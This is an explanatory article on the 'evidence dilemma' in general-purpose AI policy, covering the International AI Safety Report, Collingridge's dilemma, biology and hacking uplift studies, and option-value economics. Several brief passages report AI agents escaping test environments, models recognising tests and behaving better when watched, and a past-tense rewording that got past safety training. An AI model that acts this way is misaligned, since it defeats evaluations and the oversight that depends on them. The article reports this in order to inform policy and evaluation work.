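# The evidence dilemma in policy on general-purpose AI

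## What the evidence dilemma is and where the idea came from

The evidence dilemma is a problem in public policy on general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). If a government acts against a possible harm from AI while the evidence is still thin, its measures may prove unnecessary, useless or damaging, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The term comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. An AI company, a group of advisers to the state of California and a United Nations panel have since adopted the term, but they word it differently, which affects how readers understand it. The problem is older than the term, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a closely related one in 1980.

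### General-purpose AI and the report on its safety

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can draft a letter, translate it, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few similar ones. Under the definition in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a model also counts as general-purpose if developers can adapt it to many tasks, and it need not handle images or sound in addition to text. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, therefore qualifies. The definition covers both the model, meaning the trained mathematical core, and the system, meaning the product a company builds around it. It does not require "artificial general intelligence", possible future AI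 that would match or surpass people at almost every mental task. The breadth of general-purpose AI causes trouble for policy because nobody can test a model in advance for every way people will use it.

The report came out of the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work, and the British government started it and helps to run its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024. Ninety-six experts contributed to the January 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts.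 For both editions, the independent writers had full discretion over the content.

Neither edition recommends policies. The first leaves it to policymakers to decide how much caution a still ambiguous risk deserves. The experts therefore present the dilemma as a choice between two possible mistakes, without ranking them. As chair, Bengio has also refrained from recommending policies. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, he argued that AI was advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He then made the case for an international agreement, but as a researcher and not as chair.

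### The dilemma as the experts put it in January 2025

Bengio and the other contributors to the first edition argue that, because AI capabilities sometimes improve quickly and in ways experts did not expect, policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without a large body of research to guide them. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities and the risks they bring increase suddenly.

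The experts' example is cheating at school and university. The risk that students would pass off the output of general-purpose AI as their own work went from negligible to widespread within a year, though the experts give no figures. A university that waited for solid studies before changing its examinations would have received them after the practice had become common, while one that changed its examinations two years earlier would have had little evidence to justify doing so. The example shows how quickly a risk can grow, but it is a weak illustration of the stakes because institutions can recover from cheating by examining students differently. The case against waiting is much stronger where a harm is both large and hard to reverse, as with AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the evidence on that risk was still incomplete in January 2025.

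The faster a risk emerges, the less a government can do by reacting to it, and the more it helps to have prepared. While the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers cannot tell whether a risk will emerge at all or whether it already has, so a government can be late without knowing it.

The report's own production illustrated the dilemma. The experts stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, which far outdid earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished, and that there was no public information yet on what o3 could do in real use. According to Transformer, the team released an interim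 update in October 2025, explaining that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to capture.

The first edition mentions two kinds of remedy, both of which companies and governments were then developing:

- **Measures triggered by new evidence of risk.** A company or government decides in advance which safeguards will apply once tests or events show a specified danger. If-then commitments, which tie a named safeguard to a named capability, belong here.
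- **Duties to show safety before release.** The developer has to produce evidence that a new model is acceptably safe before the public can use it.

The two arrangements differ in what happens when evidence is missing. Under a trigger, a developer can release a model until somebody finds a sign of danger, so the public is exposed to any danger that nobody has found yet. A duty to show safety keeps the model in the laboratory until its developer has made the case for it, and the delay hurts both the developer and the people whom the model would have helped. The experts wrote only that such arrangements "may reduce" the dilemma, and their caution was justified because both depend on tests of AI models. According to the same edition, existing tests often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities.

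### The wording of February 2026

Thirteen months later Bengio and colleagues described the dilemma again, and several things had moved.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting early | Measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and ineffective ones may become entrenched |
| Waiting | Society may be unprepared; mitigation may become impossible | Society may be vulnerable, possibly to serious harm |
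| Main cause | The pace and unpredictability of AI progress | Gaps in scientific understanding, and information that developers have and others lack |
| Role in the report | One key finding among several | The problem that the whole report aims to help policymakers with |

The change in the first row matters most. In the 2025 wording, the worst result of acting early was money and effort wasted on an ineffective or unnecessary rule. That waste seems acceptable compared with the possibility that mitigation becomes impossible, so a reader could conclude that the definition itself favoured acting early. That conclusion no longer follows from the 2026 wording, in which an early measure can do damage and can also last, so both choices risk harm that is hard to undo. The 2026 definition also describes the risk of waiting slightly more mildly, since the passages that define the dilemma no longer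 mention mitigation becoming impossible.

Bengio and colleagues discuss, under another heading, the case that most clearly shows how a measure becomes entrenched. Some rules impose stricter requirements on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computation when the model is running. A threshold based on training computation may then single out the wrong models, and correcting it can be slow, because major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. This is a mild case, in which a rule becomes outdated. The passages on the dilemma do not name an early AI measure that has done harm, so "harmful" there describes a possibility that decision-makers have to consider, and the passages do not indicate how likely it is.

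The kind of measure therefore matters as much as its timing. If the objection to early action is that bad measures are hard to undo, it is a strong objection to a detailed statute but a weak one to a requirement that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

The change of cause also matters for policy. In 2025 the experts listed the gap between what companies and governments know about AI systems as a difficulty separate from the dilemma, but in 2026 it became one of the dilemma's two sources. A government can do little about the unpredictability of research, but it can require a company to disclose test results. Disclosure may not be enough, however. The second edition warns that even when evidence is available, competitive pressure and the fact that much of the harm falls on third parties still distort developers' incentives.

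Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope at the same time to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, reasoning that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. The narrower scope helps show where the concept applies. Fraud with cloned voices and sexual images made without consent were already well-established harms in January 2025, so a government that hesitates over them can hardly do so for lack of evidence that they occur, though it may have other reasons.

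### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge described the older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), calling it the "dilemma of control". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that once the need is apparent, change is expensive, difficult and slow.

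To control a technology, a society needs to know what the technology will do and be able to change its course. Collingridge argued that a society seldom has both the knowledge and the ability at once. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and build it into economic and social life. That process also makes the technology hard to change. For example, the effects of cars on a city become clear only once many people there drive, and by then they have built roads, suburbs and shops to suit cars.

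The AI version adds three things, the first of which is speed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, notes that electricity took decades to reach most households and the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months. When adoption is this fast, Collingridge's early stage, when a technology is still easy to control, may end before a legislature holds its first hearing.

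The capabilities of general-purpose AI may also jump suddenly. Collingridge described a technology as moving once from being poorly understood and easy to change to being well understood and hard to change. But a developer of general-purpose AI can replace the model inside a product that hundreds of millions of people already rely on. The product is then as embedded as any mature technology, while the new model's capabilities are as poorly understood as those of any new technology, so the early ignorance and late entrenchment that Collingridge described can occur together.

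The third addition is that AI developers have some evidence that outsiders lack. In Collingridge's early stage, nobody knows the harmful effects because they have not happened yet. AI developers, however, know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Some also use in-house systems that are more capable than anything the public can try. Outsiders could learn these things without waiting for harm to occur. Collingridge's scheme does not offer this remedy, which is limited because even developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave.

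The AI version also leaves out Collingridge's reason why late action fails, which is that society has by then organised itself around the technology. The experts of 2025 and 2026 instead describe the danger of waiting as a harm that strikes an unprepared society, and where the word "entrenching" appears in the second edition, it refers to policies. Yet both editions contain plenty of material that supports Collingridge's argument. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that repairing a fault after release disrupts the organisations that depend on the model. Open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download, cannot be recalled. A policymaker who thinks of waiting only as exposure to a future accident will underestimate this slower loss of control, which happens even if no accident occurs.

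Questions of value and authority get less room too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews what Collingridge's work offers to debates on accountability, public engagement with technology and the role of scientific experts in policy. Complete data would not settle how much risk people should accept for what benefit, or who should decide, although the term "evidence dilemma" suggests that data is what is missing. Perhaps the most obvious harm from acting too early is the loss of useful things that AI would have done. Neither edition mentions this loss when it describes the dilemma, although both acknowledge elsewhere that the benefits are large. Collingridge's own answer also differed in emphasis. He wanted societies to favour technologies that they could still correct after widespread adoption, whereas the two remedies of January 2025 both work by waiting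 for evidence or demanding it.

The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma may not be dilemmas in the strict sense. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's is not, and that policy can do justice to both sides of it. The same can be argued for AI. Evidence accumulates gradually, and a government has options between a ban and inaction, such as paying for better tests, requiring reports, or drafting a measure and holding it ready. Bengio and the other contributors to the first edition call the situation a "trade-off" a few lines after calling it a dilemma. "Trade-off" is more accurate for most decisions, though "dilemma" fits cases in which a risk may emerge suddenly and the only measures that would stop it are costly and hard to withdraw.

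### Who has taken up the term

The term spread within months. Google DeepMind used it in an April 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence to explain why researchers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would require them. The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also used it that year.

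Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) recently used the idea of the evidence dilemma in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article published on 4 December 2026 on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. They wrote it after incidents in which AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, had escaped the environments in which companies were testing them. Like the report's second edition, they trace the dilemma to companies' informational advantage and to the evaluation gap, the difference between how a model performs in tests and what it does in real use. They also refine the idea by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. People can assess a risk if they can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but they face uncertainty when either estimate is unreliable. For example, it may be well established that AI helps with certain hacking tasks while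 nobody can estimate how many more attacks will follow. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé conclude, speaking for themselves and not for the OECD, that policymakers should act on society's vulnerabilities instead of relying on forecasts alone.

The spread of the term is weaker evidence of agreement than the list of users suggests, because many of the same people are involved. Tiedrich was a senior adviser to both editions of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who chairs that report, also co-chairs the United Nations panel, and at least four other panel members contributed to the 2025 edition.

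The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI frames the dilemma differently in its preliminary report of July 2026, although it cites the second edition of Bengio's report for the term. According to the panel's summary, policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. In the chapter on governance, policymakers must choose between deciding now with "insufficient scientific grounding" and waiting until they can no longer intervene. The panel does not mention in either version that an early measure might be useless, harmful or hard to remove. It notes that countries have passed AI laws with contradictory rules and compliance costs, but it treats this as a problem of fragmentation and does not connect it with the dilemma. It also gives more prominence than other versions to the concern that most countries, including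 many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so evidence that exists somewhere may still be of no use to them.

The panel's version leans towards acting soon because it spells out only the downside of acting late, even though the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy and it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, openly urged governments to act soon. At the launch, UN News (2026) reported, he said that the science had arrived and told governments: "do not wait". *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, in The Straits Times, quotes a statement in which he added that "the cost of waiting is rising". These are a political leader's judgements and not findings of the panel, which says that the science still lags behind the technology. Before following his advice, a government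 that took its definition from the edition of February 2026 would also have to ask what the downsides of its proposed measure would be if the feared harm never came.

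## Why evidence about AI risk comes late and what it can show

A government facing the evidence dilemma usually has some evidence already, such as test scores, company reports, a few experiments and expert opinions. It must judge how much that evidence can support and whether anything better will arrive in time. Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers hold, market failures, and institutions that move more slowly than the technology. All four delay the evidence, and the last two also hamper the response once the evidence exists.

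### Four reasons for the delay

Researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular answer, so they rely on tests. But test results do not reliably show how a model will behave in real use, a problem called the evaluation gap. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the problem. Testers also cannot try every input. In another experiment, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. Models also increasingly pick up signs that they are being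 tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

A developer can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data, but companies usually disclose little about that data, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Without this information, an outsider who sees a model refuse a dangerous question cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to withhold it. The difference matters because refusals can be bypassed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried.

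Market failures affect the evidence because few companies have a reason to measure harm that falls on other people. When people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, the psychological and social harm falls on the victims rather than the model's developer. Researchers have documented this harm well, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Testing also takes time, and a company that delays a release to test more thoroughly may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

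Research institutions, like legislatures, are slow compared with AI development. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an essay by a researcher who co-authored a large trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. According to the essay, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including eight weeks in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay also reports that AI companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release.

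### Biology: what a passed test means

The fear in biology is that AI will enable untrained people to make a biological weapon. The least expensive test is to ask a model questions that a laboratory scientist would find hard. Until recently, companies used low scores to help rule out the risk, because a model that cannot answer such questions would be of little use in teaching a novice.

That reasoning stopped working in 2025. METR recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In AISI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44%.

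A high score on a biology test does not establish that the danger is real, because an attacker who has the knowledge must still obtain materials, keep cells alive, notice when a step has failed and repeat it correctly. Anthropic (2026) calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high. The company gave this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

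Experiments with people can reduce the ambiguity. Researchers give one group of novices AI and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare their performance. They call the difference "uplift". It bears on marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools already make possible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial that METR's essay discusses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for work that people can do at a computer.

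| | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 laboratory employees with no practical biology experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 biology novices |
| Task | Insert a gene into bacteria so that they make a precursor of insulin, over three days | Five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology questions and computing problems, up to 13 hours for the longest |
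| AI models | ChatGPT o1, from 2024 | The leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025 | Several models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 |
| With AI | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt | 4 of 77 completed the three core tasks (5.2%) | 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group |
| Internet only | 1 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt | 5 of 76 completed them (6.6%) | |

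AI helped novices substantially with computer-based tasks. The 95% confidence interval around Zhang and colleagues' estimate runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the lower end is a substantial gain. AISI found a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of their eight task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. More importantly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not getting the most out of the models, and people with more practice might gain more.

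The laboratory results are harder to interpret. In Hong and colleagues' trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, but this doesn't show that AI is no help, because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

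The tasks were harder than almost anyone had expected, with or without AI. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed.

Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step. They then pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it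 deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Together, the results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models help beginners a lot, and fairly likely that they help a little.

The participants' experiences help to explain the gap between results on the computer and results in the laboratory. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to hold a pipette and what healthy cells look like. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. When researchers at Los Alamos tried out an earlier version of ChatGPT, it told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. Better models and more practised users could quickly remove some of these obstacles, but manual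 skill will probably take longer to acquire.

AISI's own laboratory findings are more worrying, but hard to evaluate. AISI reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture, the only task where they could check for one. AISI did not publish the number of participants or the success rate of people without AI, so its findings show that novices can succeed with a model, but not how much of their success was due to it.

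Even a precise laboratory result would not be enough to estimate the real danger. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, as a real novice would. But an attacker could also have more than eight weeks, or a degree in biology, and trained people can recognise a model's mistakes. The trial did not cover such attackers, and METR warns in its essay that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. Uplift in the laboratory also does not imply an equal increase in attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, this would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

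The large trial's results also apply to older models. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic wrote that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, still cites this trial when it calls the laboratory evidence mixed. The computer-based evidence in the review is newer and stronger. It includes findings that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

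The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a beginner could do with the models of December 2026. Its results for the internet group will stay useful for longer, because the abilities of people without AI change slowly. They give later studies a baseline that nobody had before and that experts had disagreed strongly about, according to METR's essay. Researchers can also start earlier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a model against internet access before the model's release. The researchers had to invite more than 7,000 people to obtain 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

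### Hacking: a clear advance and an unclear one

Evidence about hacking can arrive faster because an AI model can carry out the whole task on a computer, without a novice having to perform any steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, still caused a dispute. The company described the model's hacking skills as a leap and considered it so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations. These organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Most outsiders had to judge a model that they could not use. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought that it "smells overhyped" and complained that people could not evaluate it for themselves.

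Two months later, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means writing inputs or code that use the flaw to break in.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend in exploitation. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into an index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had earlier found the two models roughly equal and had pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some comparisons used an early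 version of Mythos Preview, not the much stronger one that Project Glasswing received. Several tests were also so easy for both models that they could show little difference between them.

Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was much less certain. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The widely used and heavily audited code library curl offers a fairer test, because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that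 it did better than earlier tools. This is only one library, and Epoch AI still thinks the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging how serious a flaw is, which saves people's time.

Government testers got similarly mixed results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial commissioned by AISI, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges. They finished in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the trial cannot show how much that model would help an unskilled attacker.

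The evidence is good enough to justify repairing known flaws faster, because a model that is better at exploiting them gives defenders less time. Epoch AI expects this pressure if such models become widely available. The evidence does not yet show that AI has suddenly exposed many flaws that earlier tools could not have found.

### Biases that hide risk and biases that inflate it

The studies above are a small and uneven sample of what researchers could have studied. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, objects to high standards of proof for AI regulation and examines the causes of this unevenness. It lists biases that include selective disclosure by companies, neglect of harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent, and the influence of industry money on research. It focuses mainly on evidence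 that makes AI look safer than it is. Some of the same biases can also exaggerate a risk, so policymakers should check for errors in both directions.

Selective disclosure is the clearest example. A company has a motive to withhold embarrassing test results, but it may also gain from publicising alarming ones, because they suggest to customers and investors that its model is powerful. The sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing this in its announcement. Epoch AI's review suggests that they were right to want outside evidence but wrong to dismiss the claim, at least for exploitation.

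Slow and diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who delegate their thinking to AI, tend to go unnoticed because they are hard to measure. Difficulty of measurement can also make a risk look larger than it is, when researchers measure something easy instead of what matters. For example, biology benchmarks were easy to run and models did very well on them, so many people inferred that models would give novices more practical help than Hong and colleagues later found.

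If a harm has never happened, an assessment based only on records of past harm will put the risk at zero. Experts relying on their own judgement can err in the other direction, as when forecasters wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial. Their error is a reason to look for forecasts that someone has checked against results. It does not show that experts overestimate AI in general, and forecasts about the pace of AI progress have often been too low.

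Even careful studies receive industry funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund Hong and colleagues' trial and had a representative on its advisory board, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI provided the models for the pilot there. The companies have an interest in their products being found safe. The trial's other named funder, Sentinel Bio, supports work against biological threats, and such a funder might lean towards alarm. To guard against both pressures, Hong and colleagues registered the main comparison before participants started work, kept the people who assessed the results from knowing who had used AI, and gave the funders no authority over the design. Such precautions are a better guide to a study's reliability than the sponsor's name, though they cannot make up for studies that were never funded.

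### Questions to ask about a risk claim

- What did the researchers measure: knowledge, a written plan, a physical task or actual harm? Each step between the measurement and the harm needs evidence of its own.
- What was the comparison? A claim about marginal risk needs a group that had the internet or an older model, with the same time and money.
- Which version of which model did they test, with which safeguards, and how many stronger models have come out since?
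- If the study found no effect, was it large enough to find one? The confidence interval shows how big an effect the data still allow.
- Who were the users? Results for beginners may not hold for experts, or for beginners after another year of practice.
- Could the model have recognised the test? The question matters most when the result is reassuring.
- Who chose what to publish, what would they gain from alarm or from reassurance, and can anyone else check the data?

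## Weighing action now against waiting, with a worked example

Even after carefully questioning a risk claim, a government may have only a rough probability and a hope of better evidence. It must then decide whether to act now or wait. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, at first for building on land that could not be restored afterward and more recently for AI. They found that waiting can be better even when acting looks worthwhile on average, but only under conditions that often don't hold in AI policy.

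### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but nobody can restore an old forest after clearing it. If the owner will learn more about the forest's worth in the meantime, leaving it standing has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

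The OECD textbook chapter *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with invented figures. Keeping the forest permanently brings 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low, while keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who must decide today and chooses to keep it permanently gets 190 on average. An owner who can decide later keeps the forest if its value proves high, clears it if the value proves low, and gets 230 on average. The difference of 40 is the option value.

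Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which in simplified notation is

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

Here K is the later benefit of keeping the forest, C is the later benefit of clearing it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning (230), and the second is the result of choosing beforehand (190). The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what he learns.

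Fisher derives two conditions from this. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. AI policy can fail either condition. A ministry that postpones a rule without paying for any tests may know no more a year later. A ministry that waits to see how people use an open-weight model may learn a great deal, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

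### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Option value is a reason to delay a step that nobody can undo. That step could be releasing a model or passing a law that the legislature will never repeal. People who fear the technology and people who fear the regulation can therefore both argue for waiting, but the first group wants to delay the release and the second wants to delay the law.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He adds that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, and that sometimes every choice risks it. Losing a benefit can also be irreversible. If a rule delays a medical tool by two years, patients who die in those two years never benefit from it.

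Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how the two kinds of irreversibility pull against each other. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents pollution damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it at once. In ten years, however, the government will know whether the damage is half or one and a half times the expected amount, and in the milder case the policy would have been a waste. Waiting turns out better by $87 million. Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time:

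- If the pollution disappears half as fast, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.
- If the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it, adopting it now is better by $98 million.

The second result matters for AI because a government has some control over how easily it can reverse its own measures. Sims, an economist who has studied the same conflict in environmental policy, notes that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible damage. Pindyck's figures do not apply to AI because pollution builds up gradually. The government in his example can still prevent most of the damage after ten years, but a sudden harm from AI might leave much less to prevent.

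### Economic models of AI regulation

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that can spread through the whole economy, with generative AI as the main example. In the model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a "disaster", meaning that its harmful uses become apparent and some sectors can no longer switch back to the old one. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that none will. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, that society cares only about average results, and that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology.

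Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows. In one numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a disaster would do more damage and because the long-run benefits are so large that a short delay matters little. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller damages, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

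The long timetable depends heavily on slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, so 20 years without one lower its estimated probability only from 20% to about 8%. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about such values, so the 40 years are not a guide to a real timetable. The model's more useful result is that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and that a government can improve the outcome by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

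Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenged the assumption that people learn just as fast without using the technology. Arrow and Fisher had relied on such "independent learning", as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. If harms become visible only through use, people learn nothing about them by waiting. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. Someone who considered only the first period would adopt it if the probability of harm were below a third. But wide use in the first period also reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop. If they value the second period at 90% of the first, adoption is worthwhile in Gans's model up to a probability of about 49%. If they cannot stop, the case for caution is much stronger, although some early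 use may still be worth the risk.

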